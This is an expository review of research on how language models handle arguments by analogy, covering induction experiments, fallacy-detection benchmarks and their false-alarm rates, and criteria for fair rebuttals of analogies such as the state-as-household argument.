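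GPT-4's differences from people are less clearly mistakes. It preferred the argument from robins to ostriches over the argument from robins to all birds, and the conclusion about ostriches is more probable. It also gave more weight to diverse evidence than people did, which is usually good statistical practice. Even its preference for arguing from flies and orangutans to bees, rather than from flies alone, is defensible if the examples turned up by chance, because a second animal with the property makes it more likely that bees have it. But if a helpful person picked the examples, including orangutans suggests that the property has nothing to do with being an insect, which weakens the argument.

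Whether a model matches human judgment is therefore a separate question from whether it is right. Han and colleagues measured how closely models match people, and they note that a model may differ from people because it makes fewer errors. In their second experiment, people and models rated 1,168 arguments one at a time. GPT-4's ratings of arguments about a particular category followed people's almost as closely as the similarity-coverage model's predictions did. Its ratings of arguments from one mammal to all mammals had no correlation with people's, perhaps because its training had made it less likely to accept broad claims based on little evidence. Inferring that all mammals have a property because dogs do may well be a hasty generalisation, so human ratings of these arguments are a poor standard of correctness.

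### Members and lookalikes

Arguments from a category to its members come closer to having right answers. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four small open models whether, for example, corgis are "daxable" given that dogs are. Half of the 4,032 pairs contained a true member of the category, and the rest contained an outsider, many of which the researchers picked because they resembled the category. By one of their measures, headlights are more similar to vehicles than sleds are.

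The models (two versions of Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) answered between 79 and 90 per cent of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50. They mostly answered yes for members of the category, even unusual ones, and no for non-members. But within each group, they favoured yes more strongly when the two categories were more similar. People similarly extend a property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, though they agree that penguins are birds.

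Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of each model's internal activity that carried information about membership. They copied that activity from one question into another and checked whether the answer changed as it should. At the best location in each model, the answer changed correctly in 80 to 85 per cent of a balanced set of cases, but in only 63 to 67 per cent when all the members were dissimilar to their category and all the non-members resembled it. That comparison used a similarity measure based on human judgments, and with one based on word use the drop was only 3 to 5 points. The models therefore represented membership in a way that was mixed with similarity.

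Favouring robins over penguins isn't clearly a mistake, because "birds are daxable" allows exceptions and "all birds are daxable" does not. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, tested this distinction on models that take both images and text. Two of the models passed preliminary tests on recognising animals and understanding "all" and "some". Both extended a new property to a particular bear most readily after hearing that all bears have it, less readily after "bears have it", and least after "some bears have it". Four-year-olds and adults follow the same order. The study measures agreement with people, but ranking "all bears" first is also logically correct, since what is true of all bears must be true of this one.

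### Invented creatures

All these models had been trained on a great deal of text about birds and bears, so their answers may reflect what they had learned about particular animals. Sobotka and colleagues removed this possibility by inventing eight entities and arranging them in a tree that splits in two at each of three levels. The two entities in each lowest-level pair share six properties, and each shares four with the neighbouring pair and two with the other four entities. The names and properties are nonsense words, so a typical training sentence is "bisder chubbles bragely". No sentence mentions a category, so a model can learn the groups only from the properties their members share.

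The researchers mixed these sentences into the ordinary training text of two families of open models, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion). They gave one entity an extra property, P, and never mentioned P together with its partner, the target E. Each of the six entities outside this pair received an extra property of its own, C₁ to C₆. A model that has learned the groups should find P more likely for E than the other six. The induction advantage measures by how much:

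advantage = average over f of [log p(P | f(E)) − (1/6) · Σ log p(Cᵢ | f(E))],

where f is one of twelve sentence frames, such as "It is known that …". If a model gave P a probability of 2 per cent and each of the others 0.5 per cent, the advantage would be ln 4, or about 1.4. An advantage of zero means no preference.

Training produced a positive advantage in both families, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. The models' internal representations of the eight names also reflected the groups. A clustering program used them to reconstruct the whole tree for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and nearly all of it for a small Pythia model. When training continued without the invented sentences, the models lost both the facts and the grouping within a few hundred steps.

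Models that were first trained on more ordinary text gained a larger advantage from the invented sentences, but larger models gained a smaller one from the same sentences. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise each fact separately, whereas a small one must save capacity by learning the groups. In support, they found that the larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and had a smaller advantage early in training. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the models also differed in learning rate, which each kept from its original training. The experiment also held the amount of data fixed, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data.

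It is also not obvious that a smaller advantage is worse. Sobotka and colleagues call an inference correct if it follows the tree they built. This standard doesn't measure agreement with people, and it can't measure truth because there is no fact about whether E has P. A careful reader who had seen P attributed to one entity thousands of times and never to its partner might well conclude that the partner lacks P.

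The last experiment is more relevant to arguments. The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models to group one entity with a second, then gave them prompts whose sentences grouped it with a third. After a few repetitions, the models extended a new property of the first entity to the third more readily than to the second, so the prompt had overridden what they learned in training. A user can correct an outdated classification this way, but a misleading text can also make a model treat unlike things as alike, which is what a false analogy is meant to do. However, these models were small, had not been trained to follow instructions or question what they read, and had no independent reason to doubt the new grouping.

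### When likeness is beside the point

If cats carry a newly discovered gene, lions probably carry it too, but if cats have a newly discovered disease, mice may be a better guess than lions, because the cats may have caught it from mice. The psychologist Douglas Medin and three colleagues studied such arguments in *A Relevance Theory of Induction* (2003). People find "bananas have property P, so monkeys do" stronger than "mice have property P, so monkeys do", because monkeys eat bananas. The similarity-coverage model cannot explain this, since monkeys are much more similar to mice than to bananas.

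Han and colleagues tried a few of these arguments on GPT-4. It agreed with people about the bananas and gave the monkey's diet as a reason. It also agreed that a property shared by fleas and butterflies is more likely to belong to sparrows than one shared by fleas and dogs, but it gave the false explanation that birds are more closely related to insects than to mammals.

GPT-4 did worse on arguments where the property should have outweighed the overall similarity between categories. For example, learning that poodles can bite through wire is better evidence that German shepherds can too than learning that Dobermanns can, because German shepherds presumably bite harder than poodles. GPT-4 chose the Dobermanns as the better evidence, since they are more like German shepherds. Han and colleagues included four arguments of this kind, and GPT-4 went by overall similarity every time, even though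 they prompted it to write down its reasoning first. They call these results little more than anecdotal because they collected only one answer per argument.

*LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) reports a larger test of a closely related skill, telling relevant differences from irrelevant ones. For example, airplanes are fast, and red airplanes are too, but airplanes with broken engines are not, so a broken engine is a relevant difference and colour is not. For 199 pairs of a category and a feature, the researchers compared how likely the feature was, according to each model, after different descriptions. They tested ten sizes of Pythia and two of OLMo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters.

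A model passed if it gave "fast" a lower probability after the broken engines than after an irrelevant detail such as the colour. Models of every size passed between 45 and 58 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Helpful details such as strong engines should have made "fast" more probable than it was after plain "airplanes". They did so in 82 per cent of cases for the smallest Pythia model, but in only about half for the largest models. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the plain statement more firmly, and found some support for this by training a small model from scratch. Helpful details almost never raised the probability when the model was trained only on plain repetitions of a fact, but did so 62 per cent of the time when it was trained on the fact together with the conditions that affect it.

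This test measures whether models are right rather than whether they resemble people, but only indirectly. In more than three-quarters of cases, the models gave "fast" a higher probability after "slow airplanes are" than after "airplanes with broken engines are". They may have learned only that "slow" and "fast" often occur together. All the models were also base models, which continue a text and have no training in answering questions. If asked directly, a reasoning model of late 2026 would very probably say that a broken engine makes an airplane slow, but that question already names the relevant difference.

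## Telling bad analogies from good ones

Someone using a language model to check an argument by analogy may want to know whether the argument is flawed (detection), what kind of flaw it has (classification or naming), or why it fails (explanation). Researchers seldom test explanation. A model could call the household argument flawed just because it calls most political arguments flawed, or label the argument a false analogy just because the text contains the word "like". Only an explanation that mentions taxes, currency or lifespan would help a person who believed the argument.

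Most tests cover fallacies, the common types of bad argument, and false analogy is at best one type among many.

### A rule for making false analogies

The most detailed figures on false analogy come from Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*. They collected 502 posts from a Reddit forum for deliberately silly science questions, such as "If coconuts have hair and produce milk, why aren't they mammals?" Two of the researchers gave each post one or more labels from a list of 14 fallacies. False analogy was the third most common, with 88 of the 621 labels.

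Other fallacies were rare, so the researchers also generated examples with rules written in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from stated facts. For two different things a and b, and two properties X and Y, the rule for false analogy requires that

- a and b both have X,
- a has Y, and
- b does not have Y.

For example, the words "kid" and "kidney" share their first three letters, but a kid grows into an adult and a kidney does not. Claude 3.7 received the rule with examples and wrote new facts of the same kind. Prolog then selected the combinations of facts that satisfied the rule, and Claude turned them into sentences, producing 20 for each of 11 fallacies.

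The rule ensures that the conclusion is false, but it doesn't test whether the similarity supports that conclusion. "Dogs and dolphins both begin with d; dogs are mammals; so dolphins are mammals" is as bad as the argument about kidneys, yet the rule excludes it because its conclusion is true. "Robins and ostriches both have feathers; robins fly; so ostriches fly" satisfies the rule, though feathers would be decent evidence for someone who knew nothing else about ostriches. A model could therefore do well on the generated sentences just by recognizing false conclusions.

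### Sound sentences marked as flawed

To measure false alarms, Xu and colleagues added 502 logically sound sentences of similar length from ordinary web pages. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 then judged whether each item contained a logical error. They caught almost all the flawed items but also flagged many sound ones. For example, Claude 3.7 objected that the advice that beginners should start on a flat board was too general.

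The version of the study published at the AAAI conference in 2026 reports the results as F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are really flawed) and recall (the share of flawed items that the model flags). If a model misses nothing, and there are as many sound items as flawed ones, its false-alarm rate a follows from its score:

F1 = 2/(2 + a), so a = 2/F1 − 2.

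The nine scores on the Reddit posts ranged from 0.845 to 0.934, which implies false-alarm rates of 14 to 37 per cent. These rates are upper limits, since any missed flaws would also have lowered the scores.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models overanalyse, so they flag sound sentences more often, but are better at naming the flaw. The table compares three reasoning models with a model from the same company that did not reason before answering. The last two columns show how often each model included "false analogy" among its labels when that label was correct.

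| Model | Detection (F1) | Implied false alarms | Naming score | False analogy, Reddit | False analogy, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.934 | 14% | −174 | 74% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning | about 0.85 | about 34% | −129 | 74% | 65% |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.873 | 29% | −254 | 60% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7, reasoning | 0.863 | 32% | −236 | 69% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | about 0.85 | about 34% | −126 | 75% | 95% |
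| o3-mini, reasoning | 0.891 | 24% | −8 | 75% | 100% |

The first half of their conclusion depends mostly on DeepSeek. Reasoning made little difference to Claude's false alarms, and o3-mini raised fewer than GPT-4o.

The prompt probably inflated all these rates, because it introduced the items as "sentences with logical errors" before asking whether each one contained an error. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models were biased towards assuming that a fallacy must be present, but the prompt's wording gave them reason to assume it. The rates are also weak evidence of how often a model rejects a good analogy, because the researchers did not choose the sound sentences for containing analogies. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms.

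### Naming the flaw

The naming score is higher when a model lists the right labels first. A correct label in position i of the model's list adds 1/i, and a wrong one subtracts 1/i. For example, a correct label followed by two wrong ones scores 1 − 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6. The scores in the table are totals for the Reddit posts.

The reasoning model scored higher in all three pairs. Part of o3-mini's lead comes from giving fewer labels than any other model, so it lost fewer points for wrong ones. That can't explain Claude's improvement, because Claude gave more labels with reasoning than without (1,836 against 1,510). The scale is odd, though, because all nine totals were negative and a model that never named a fallacy would have ranked first with a score of zero.

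Reasoning did not consistently help models recognise false analogies in particular. It helped Claude on the Reddit posts and made no difference to the other two pairs. On the generated sentences, R1 and the reasoning version of Claude recognised fewer false analogies than their counterparts. Each of those percentages is based on 20 sentences, so Claude's drop from 90 to 75 per cent is a difference of three sentences. The scores also count an answer as correct whenever the model's list includes "false analogy", so a model that listed all 14 fallacies every time would score 100 per cent. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the models used the label wrongly.

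### Other tests of naming

Newer studies of naming fallacies barely cover false analogy. Several use LOGIC, a collection of examples from educational websites. None of its 13 categories is false analogy, although some combine several fallacies. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) tried to improve classification on LOGIC by giving models typical patterns of each fallacy. One model explained why each training example was fallacious, and OpenAI's o4-mini extracted a few patterns per category from the examples and explanations. One pattern for irrelevant authority was using someone's experience as proof of authority on an unrelated subject.

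o4-mini classified 61.7 per cent of the test examples correctly when given only the names of the categories. Adding the patterns raised this to 72.2 per cent, and also adding similar examples with their explanations raised it to 74.2 per cent. The models did best on fallacies with a recognisable structure, such as circular reasoning, and much worse on those that depend on context, such as equivocation, which uses one word in two senses. False analogy would probably be one of the harder ones, because a bad analogy can have exactly the same wording as a good one.

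*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 46 argumentation tasks into one benchmark, so readers can compare how well a single model detects fallacies and how well it names them. With a few examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 score of 0.87 at deciding whether a comment was a personal attack, 0.51 at choosing among LOGIC's 13 categories, and 0.08 at finding and naming fallacies in American election debates. The debate task also required the model to mark exactly where each fallacy began and ended, so that score understates its ability to name them. The results are averages over all the fallacies in a collection, with no separate figure for false analogy.

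Telling the models to think step by step often made their answers worse. Llama's score on LOGIC fell to 0.30, from 0.48 with a plain instruction. Qwen3-32B probably did worse because it used up its word limit before reaching an answer on 78 per cent of the problems in this part of the benchmark. In those cases, the researchers assigned it a random answer.

Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Follow My Lead*, with 232 kinds of fallacy and one example of each. They broke each fallacy's definition into yes-or-no questions, then added a chart of the fallacies that models tend to confuse.

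| Help given | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 42.2% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 55.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% |
| Questions and chart | 62.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

The questions alone helped Claude and hurt the other two models, while the full method helped all three. But Wang and colleagues built the chart from the models' mistakes on the same 232 statements they used for the final test, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. The test also has only one example of each kind of fallacy, so any score for false analogy would have to be 0 or 100 per cent.

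Every statement in that test is fallacious, as is every example in LOGIC. A model that saw fallacies everywhere would lose nothing on either.

### Right names and wrong reasons

A model may name a fallacy correctly for a bad reason. Papadopulos and colleagues gave o4-mini the claim that people nowadays vote only with their emotions, and asked it to reduce the claim to a logical form and match that form to a known pattern. It produced "All A only do B instead of C" and matched this to generalising from a small sample. The label, hasty generalisation, was correct, but the form does not include a sample.

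A model can also raise a good objection but give the wrong label. One example in LOGIC is a friend's claim that anyone who sneezes more than three times has the coronavirus. GPT-4.1-mini called this a hasty generalisation because it treats a symptom as proof of the disease and ignores other causes. The answer counted as wrong because the official label is irrelevant authority, since the friend is not a doctor. But the model's objection would be more useful to the friend than the official label.

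Asking models for explanations doesn't reliably improve their labels. When Papadopulos and colleagues had six models justify their choice in two sentences, five became slightly less accurate and one gained 0.3 percentage points. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, had more success by putting the explanation first. A model explained the text and turned its explanation into a question about the argument, then a model chose the label using both the text and the question. With GPT-3.5, now an old model, these questions worked especially well for false analogy. But Jeong and colleagues report this only as a ranking of prompts, and the best of several prompts may still be wrong most of the time.

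None of this measures how well models explain what is wrong with an analogy. Xu and colleagues asked for an explanation with every verdict but did not grade the explanations, and they acknowledge that a correct label doesn't prove understanding. On the LSAT, models usually gave good reasons for their correct answers, but they were choosing from answers supplied by the test.

### When annotators disagree

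People find it difficult to name fallacies too. Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023), in *MAFALDA*, re-examined 200 texts from earlier collections and discussed each fallacious passage until they agreed on one label or accepted several. They accepted at least two labels for 65 of 203 passages, or 32 per cent. One passage argues that a candidate who won the last New Hampshire primary will win the next. A reader could say that it invents a causal link between the two elections, or that the link is real, because a past winner is better known, but exaggerated.

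The researchers then gave 20 of the texts to four other people. Their F1 scores against the agreed labels averaged 0.75 for judging whether a passage was fallacious, but only 0.19 when they also had to name the right kind of fallacy. GPT-3.5 showed a similar gap on all 200 texts, scoring 0.63 and 0.14. So tests that accept only one label will count some of a model's defensible answers as errors.

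Collections like this one are also too small to show much about how well models detect a single fallacy. The 203 passages cover more than 20 kinds, about ten or fewer each on average, and the rarest kinds appear fewer than three times. Even a model that correctly named every false analogy among them would have been tested on only a handful of cases.

Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. A model that applied this definition strictly would classify every argument by analogy as a fallacy, even a good one like Schaumann's guess about meperidine, because no argument by analogy is conclusive.

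### Can the text alone settle it?

Whether a passage is fallacious can depend on facts it doesn't mention. Helwe and colleagues give the example of a warning to use disinfectant or catch Covid-19. To one reader this is sensible advice, but another who believes the virus does not spread through contaminated surfaces may see it as an attempt to frighten people.

Many analogies can't be judged from their wording alone, because whether they hold depends on facts the argument leaves out. Suppose someone writes, "The firm that carelessly repaired the lift had to pay, so the firm that carelessly built the crane should pay too." In the negligence cases, the answer depended on whether the injured workman had been able to inspect the crane, and the sentence omits that fact. Likewise, comparing a state to a household works better if the state borrows in a foreign currency, though the argument may be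 worded the same way in either case.

When an analogy fails because the likeness is irrelevant, readers can often tell from the text and some common sense. For example, no fact about kidneys would make their spelling relevant to whether they grow up. When an analogy fails because of a relevant difference, readers usually need facts about the source and the target. The Reddit posts are mostly jokes, and a joke works only if readers see the absurdity at once. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence that a model could judge a serious analogy in law or economics.

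A benchmark could avoid this problem by stating the relevant facts and presenting its analogies in pairs. For example, the workman could inspect the crane in one version but not in the other. A model that gave both versions the same verdict would be responding to the wording or topic and ignoring the difference that matters. Half of the items would be sound analogies, so the benchmark could also measure the false-alarm rate, which existing tests lack.

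### Why most accusations can be wrong

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong most of the time when it flags an analogy as bad. Suppose 10 per cent of the analogies in a discussion are bad, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the bad ones but also 30 per cent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 analogies, 100 are bad and 900 are good. The detector flags 90 of the bad ones and 270 of the good ones, so only 90 of the 360 analogies it flags, or a quarter, are bad.

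In general, if p is the share of bad analogies, h the share of those that the detector catches, and a its false-alarm rate, the share of accusations that are right is

ph / (ph + (1 − p)a).

The result depends heavily on p. The same detector gives very different results in different settings:

| Bad analogies | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 14% |

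The first row resembles a benchmark with equal numbers of flawed and sound items, on which the detector would appear to perform fairly well. Nobody knows the true share of bad analogies in ordinary debate, and it may well be higher than 10 per cent among arguments that people choose to have checked. But if the share is 10 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 10 per cent for half of the accusations to be right, and to about 1 per cent for nine in ten. The lowest false-alarm rate implied by Xu and colleagues' scores was 14 per cent, although they tested ordinary sentences and used a prompt that encouraged suspicion.

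The detector is much more reliable when it passes an analogy than when it flags one. It passes 640 of the 1,000 analogies, and only 10 of those are bad. It could therefore help decide which arguments deserve a closer look, as long as nobody treats a flag as a final judgment. Helwe and colleagues similarly warn against using such models to flag a text as fallacious without a manual check.

A false alarm is also unfair to the person who made the argument. They have to defend sound reasoning, and the audience may stop listening before they do. If a model wrongly flags 30 per cent of good analogies, and its errors are independent, a speaker who offers ten good analogies has a 97 per cent chance of being falsely accused at least once.

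A model can also wrongly flag one side's good analogies more often than the other's, and its overall accuracy would not show this. If both parties offered the same number of good analogies, and the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of one party's and 40 per cent of the other's, the average false alarm rate would be 30 per cent. But the second party would have to defend its good analogies twice as often. This could happen if the second party's examples were less familiar to the model, or if the model rated its conclusions less believable.

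Calling an argument a "false analogy" without explaining why makes the unfairness worse, because it gives the speaker nothing to answer. If the critic says which difference matters and why, the speaker can reply that the difference doesn't exist or doesn't affect the conclusion, and the audience can judge the reply.

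## Writing a fair rebuttal

A critic who names the difference that breaks an analogy may still misstate the argument, pass over its good points or claim to have proved too much. "Fair" is a vague word, so it helps to split it into requirements that someone else can check. A fair rebuttal of an argument by analogy does six things:

1. It states the analogy in a form its author would accept. The test is to ask the author, or someone else who believes the argument.
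2. It supplies the most charitable missing premise that fits the author's words.
3. It names a relevant difference and shows why it matters. If one imagines the difference away, the argument should become clearly stronger.
4. It concedes whatever part of the comparison survives.
5. It claims only that the argument fails. The conclusion may still be true, as it may after a refutation by parallel argument.
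6. It applies the same standard to analogies on either side. The test is to give the same critic an equally weak analogy for the opposite conclusion.

A rebuttal could meet all six requirements and still get its facts wrong, so the facts need a separate check. A rebuttal of a sound analogy is a false alarm, even if it is polite and careful.

### Charity and its limits

The first two requirements come from the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should prefer the reading on which a speaker makes the most sense. The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle in 1959, and W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson later used it to explain how anyone could translate an unknown language. Critics have two reasons to follow it. People seldom believe plain nonsense, so a reading that makes an argument absurd is probably a misreading. Also, refuting a weak version of an argument leaves any stronger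 version unanswered, so the audience learns little about whether to believe the conclusion.

These two reasons conflict when there is a better argument than the one the author gave. The household argument, for example, leaves out why a state should share a household's fate. A critic could fill the gap with any of these premises:

- Whatever is true of a household is true of a state.
- A state faces the same limits on its income and borrowing as a household does.
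- A state goes bankrupt if its debt keeps growing faster than its income.

Hardly anyone believes the premise that states and households are alike in everything, and a single counterexample refutes it. The author needs the premise about shared limits and would probably recognise it. The premise about debt outgrowing income is the most defensible, but the author said nothing about growth. A critic who supplied it would be agreeing with an argument nobody had made, and people who think any yearly deficit leads to bankruptcy would still think so.

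This is the main objection to charity, and it limits the principle but doesn't refute it. Govier warned that refuting a premise the critic supplied may not affect the analogy. Defending such a premise can also leave the analogy unaffected. The critic should therefore judge the argument with the premise about shared limits. If a narrower argument would work, the critic can offer it as their own suggestion.

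### Three rebuttals of the household argument

The three invented rebuttals below all answer the argument that a state running a deficit every year will go bankrupt, as an overspending household does. One attacks a straw man:

> The comparison between a state and a household fails. People who make it think that borrowing is always wrong, but families borrow to buy houses, and nobody calls them reckless. If borrowing were always wrong, no country should ever have built a railway on credit.

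Another finds a real difference but overclaims:

> The argument is that a state that overspends every year will go bankrupt, because it faces the same limits as a household. A state doesn't face the same limits, because a household's earners retire, while a state goes on indefinitely and can replace old loans with new ones. So a state can never go bankrupt in its own currency, and deficits do no harm. A state is like a growing company, which can borrow every year and prosper.

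The last one is fair:

> The argument is that yearly overspending adds to a household's debts until lenders refuse to lend more, and that a state with yearly deficits will end the same way because it faces the same limits. But a household has to repay its loans while its members still earn, whereas a state never retires and can keep replacing old loans with new ones. If its economy keeps growing, its debt can rise every year without becoming an ever heavier burden, so yearly deficits alone don't lead to bankruptcy. The comparison is right that interest uses up money the state could spend on something else, and that lenders may stop lending to a state whose debt keeps outgrowing its income. This state may be in that position, but one would have to show that from its debt and growth. Comparing the state to a company that borrows to expand wouldn't settle the matter either, because a state's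 borrowing may not make its income grow.

| Requirement | Straw man | Overclaiming | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the analogy acceptably | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supplies a charitable premise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Names a relevant difference and shows why it matters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concedes what survives | No | No | Yes |
| Claims only that the argument fails | Yes | No | Yes |
| Applies the same standard to both sides | Can't tell | No | Yes |

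The straw man earns a point for its modest last sentence, but that point should not count. The household argument is about deficits that recur every year, while the rebuttal answers a claim about borrowing in general. Its mortgage example even fits the original argument, since families have to pay off their mortgages. A rebuttal that fails the first requirement has answered a different argument, however well it does on the others, so adding up the points would be misleading.

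The overclaiming rebuttal may do more harm to its own side. A supporter of the household argument could reply that Russia defaulted in August 1998 on treasury bills in roubles, its own currency. That disproves the claim that such defaults never happen, and listeners might conclude that the household argument is sound, even though the point about retirement still stands. The rebuttal also replaces one loose analogy with another by comparing a state to a company. A company prospers on borrowed money only if what it buys earns more than the interest, but a state may borrow for things that earn nothing.

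The fair rebuttal relies on one difference and leaves out a more contested one, the power to create money. A critic needs only one relevant difference, and the least disputable one gives the other side the least to attack. But being fair makes this rebuttal more than three times as long as the straw man, and an impatient reader might prefer the short one.

### Asking useful critical questions

To find a difference that matters, a model first has to find where the argument is weak. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives an example of questions that do this for an analogy. Someone says they went without sunscreen yesterday and were fine, so you don't need it today. Good questions here are whether the weather, the time in the sun and the two people's skin are alike, and whether there was another similar day when the speaker did need sunscreen. These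 are versions of Walton's questions about relevant differences and a third case.

The benchmark uses 220 passages from real debates and online discussions, on subjects from American elections to airline policy. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled almost 5,000 questions about them. A question was useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and invalid if, for instance, it was too general or brought in ideas that the passage did not contain. Even these specialists often disagreed about which questions would challenge an argument. In the last round of training, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

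Thirteen teams competed on this task in 2025. Each system wrote three questions for each of 34 passages, and its score was the percentage that were useful (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*). The winning team scored 67.6% by having GPT-4o write eight candidates per passage and then pick the best three. With a simple prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 44.1% and Gemma 2 9B scored 52.9%.

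Telling a model what type of argument it is questioning can help. Three of the four best teams reported better results when they gave their models descriptions of argument types, which come with standard questions such as Walton's for analogies. The winning team found that these descriptions made the questions better but less varied, so it wrote half its candidate questions without them. Another team found that the descriptions made the questions rigid and formulaic. The official scores combine all types of argument, so we can't tell from them whether models question analogies better or worse than other arguments.

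All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well write more useful questions. Anyone can submit a newer system to the *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard*, run by HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country, but its scoring may undervalue original questions. A program compares each question with ones that people have already labelled, and counts it as invalid if none is close enough. In the 2025 competition, automatic matching identified 51 of the winner's questions as useful, and people who read the unmatched ones found 18 more. Without that manual check, the runner-up would have won. The leaderboard now uses about 70 labelled questions for matching, which should reduce the problem.

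Calvo Figueras and Agerri also tried having models label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a moderate kappa of 0.57 when it only had to match a new question to one that people had labelled. When models had to apply the labels themselves, none of the three tested scored above 0.1, barely better than chance. These models could write many useful questions but could not reliably tell which ones were useful, and a critic needs to do both.

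### Restating an argument without changing it

The requirements to state the analogy acceptably and to supply its missing premise correspond to argument reconstruction, in which a model lists a passage's premises, including the unstated ones, and the conclusion they are meant to support. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAR, a program that does this by prompting a language model repeatedly and checking its output. The team ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspaper columns and language models. The reconstructions had about eight premises on average, and about 41 per cent of the premises were unstated. A critic who refused to supply any missing premises would misrepresent most of these arguments.

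Ryu and colleagues judged reconstructions on validity and faithfulness. A reconstruction is valid if its premises guarantee its conclusion, which a conventional program can check after a model translates the sentences into logic. It is faithful if it preserves the author's intent without adding or distorting anything. To measure faithfulness, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare each method's reconstructions with GAAR's. The last column shows how often the other method won, excluding ties.

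| Method | Valid | More faithful than GAAR |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning effort | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| AAR, an earlier program | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR | 100% | – |

AAR illustrates the objection to charity. Its designers built it for comments in peer reviews and required every reconstruction to be valid. Every reconstruction in the test was valid, but often because AAR had changed what the author said. It recast 80.6 per cent of inductive arguments, whose premises only make the conclusion likely, as deductive ones, whose premises are supposed to guarantee it. In 44.2 per cent of its reconstructions at least one premise was wrong, for example because "this medicine reduces cold symptoms" had become "all medicines reduce cold symptoms". The attempt to strengthen the argument's logic thus produced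 a premise that is easy to refute, and a critic who attacked it would be attacking a straw man.

GAAR avoids much of this, but its perfect validity means less than it seems to. Ryu and colleagues make arguments by analogy valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". That premise would make the household argument valid too. But the critic disputes whether the likeness supports the conclusion, and the added premise doesn't explain why it might. A charitable critic would want the premise about shared limits on income and borrowing.

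Faithfulness therefore matters more for a fair rebuttal. The evidence on it is encouraging, but it only compares methods with each other. GPT-5.2 and Claude did almost as well with a single prompt as GAAR did with its repeated checks. A win rate near 50 per cent shows that two methods are about equally faithful, but both could still distort many arguments. GAAR ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the judge, although two other judge models also preferred GAAR. A human expert agreed with the judge on 89.2 per cent of 120 comparisons. The scores combine analogies with other types of argument.

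### Specific objections and vague ones

Models have sometimes replied to a flawed argument without challenging it. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both a student who believed a fallacious statement from an American presidential debate and the student's teacher. In 53 per cent of these conversations, the teacher never explicitly challenged the student. In 90 per cent, it relied on the single strategy of suggesting that the student consider the broader context and balanced perspectives. In 43 per cent, it used terms such as "ad hominem" without explaining them properly.

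Advice to consider the context is useless to someone who believes the household argument, because it applies equally to every argument and doesn't identify a difference between the things being compared. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Shi and colleagues got better results from the same kind of model by giving it a procedure. Their system works out whether a student's reply lacks evidence, lacks a link between evidence and claim, or has flawed reasoning, then responds to that problem. The pilot covered fallacies in general, without separate figures for false analogies.

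Models seem more likely than people to rebut an argument without attacking the person who made it. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026) compares how human debaters and models reply to attacks on a speaker's character. The human debaters gave a logical rebuttal in 59 per cent of cases and attacked the opponent's character in 32 per cent. The models gave logical rebuttals in 67 to 76 per cent of cases, but when they did attack the opponent, they often became openly aggressive or toxic.

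A logical rebuttal may still be unfair, but researchers who grade rebuttals usually don't grade fairness. *Defend* (2026), for example, describes a tool that helps scientists answer peer reviewers. A language model scored the tool's rebuttals for factual correctness and strength of refutation. Adding relevant literature made the rebuttals more accurate but no stronger. A rebuttal can score well on both measures without conceding what the reviewer got right, and one that overclaims could score higher for strength.

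### How models answer questions about their own arguments

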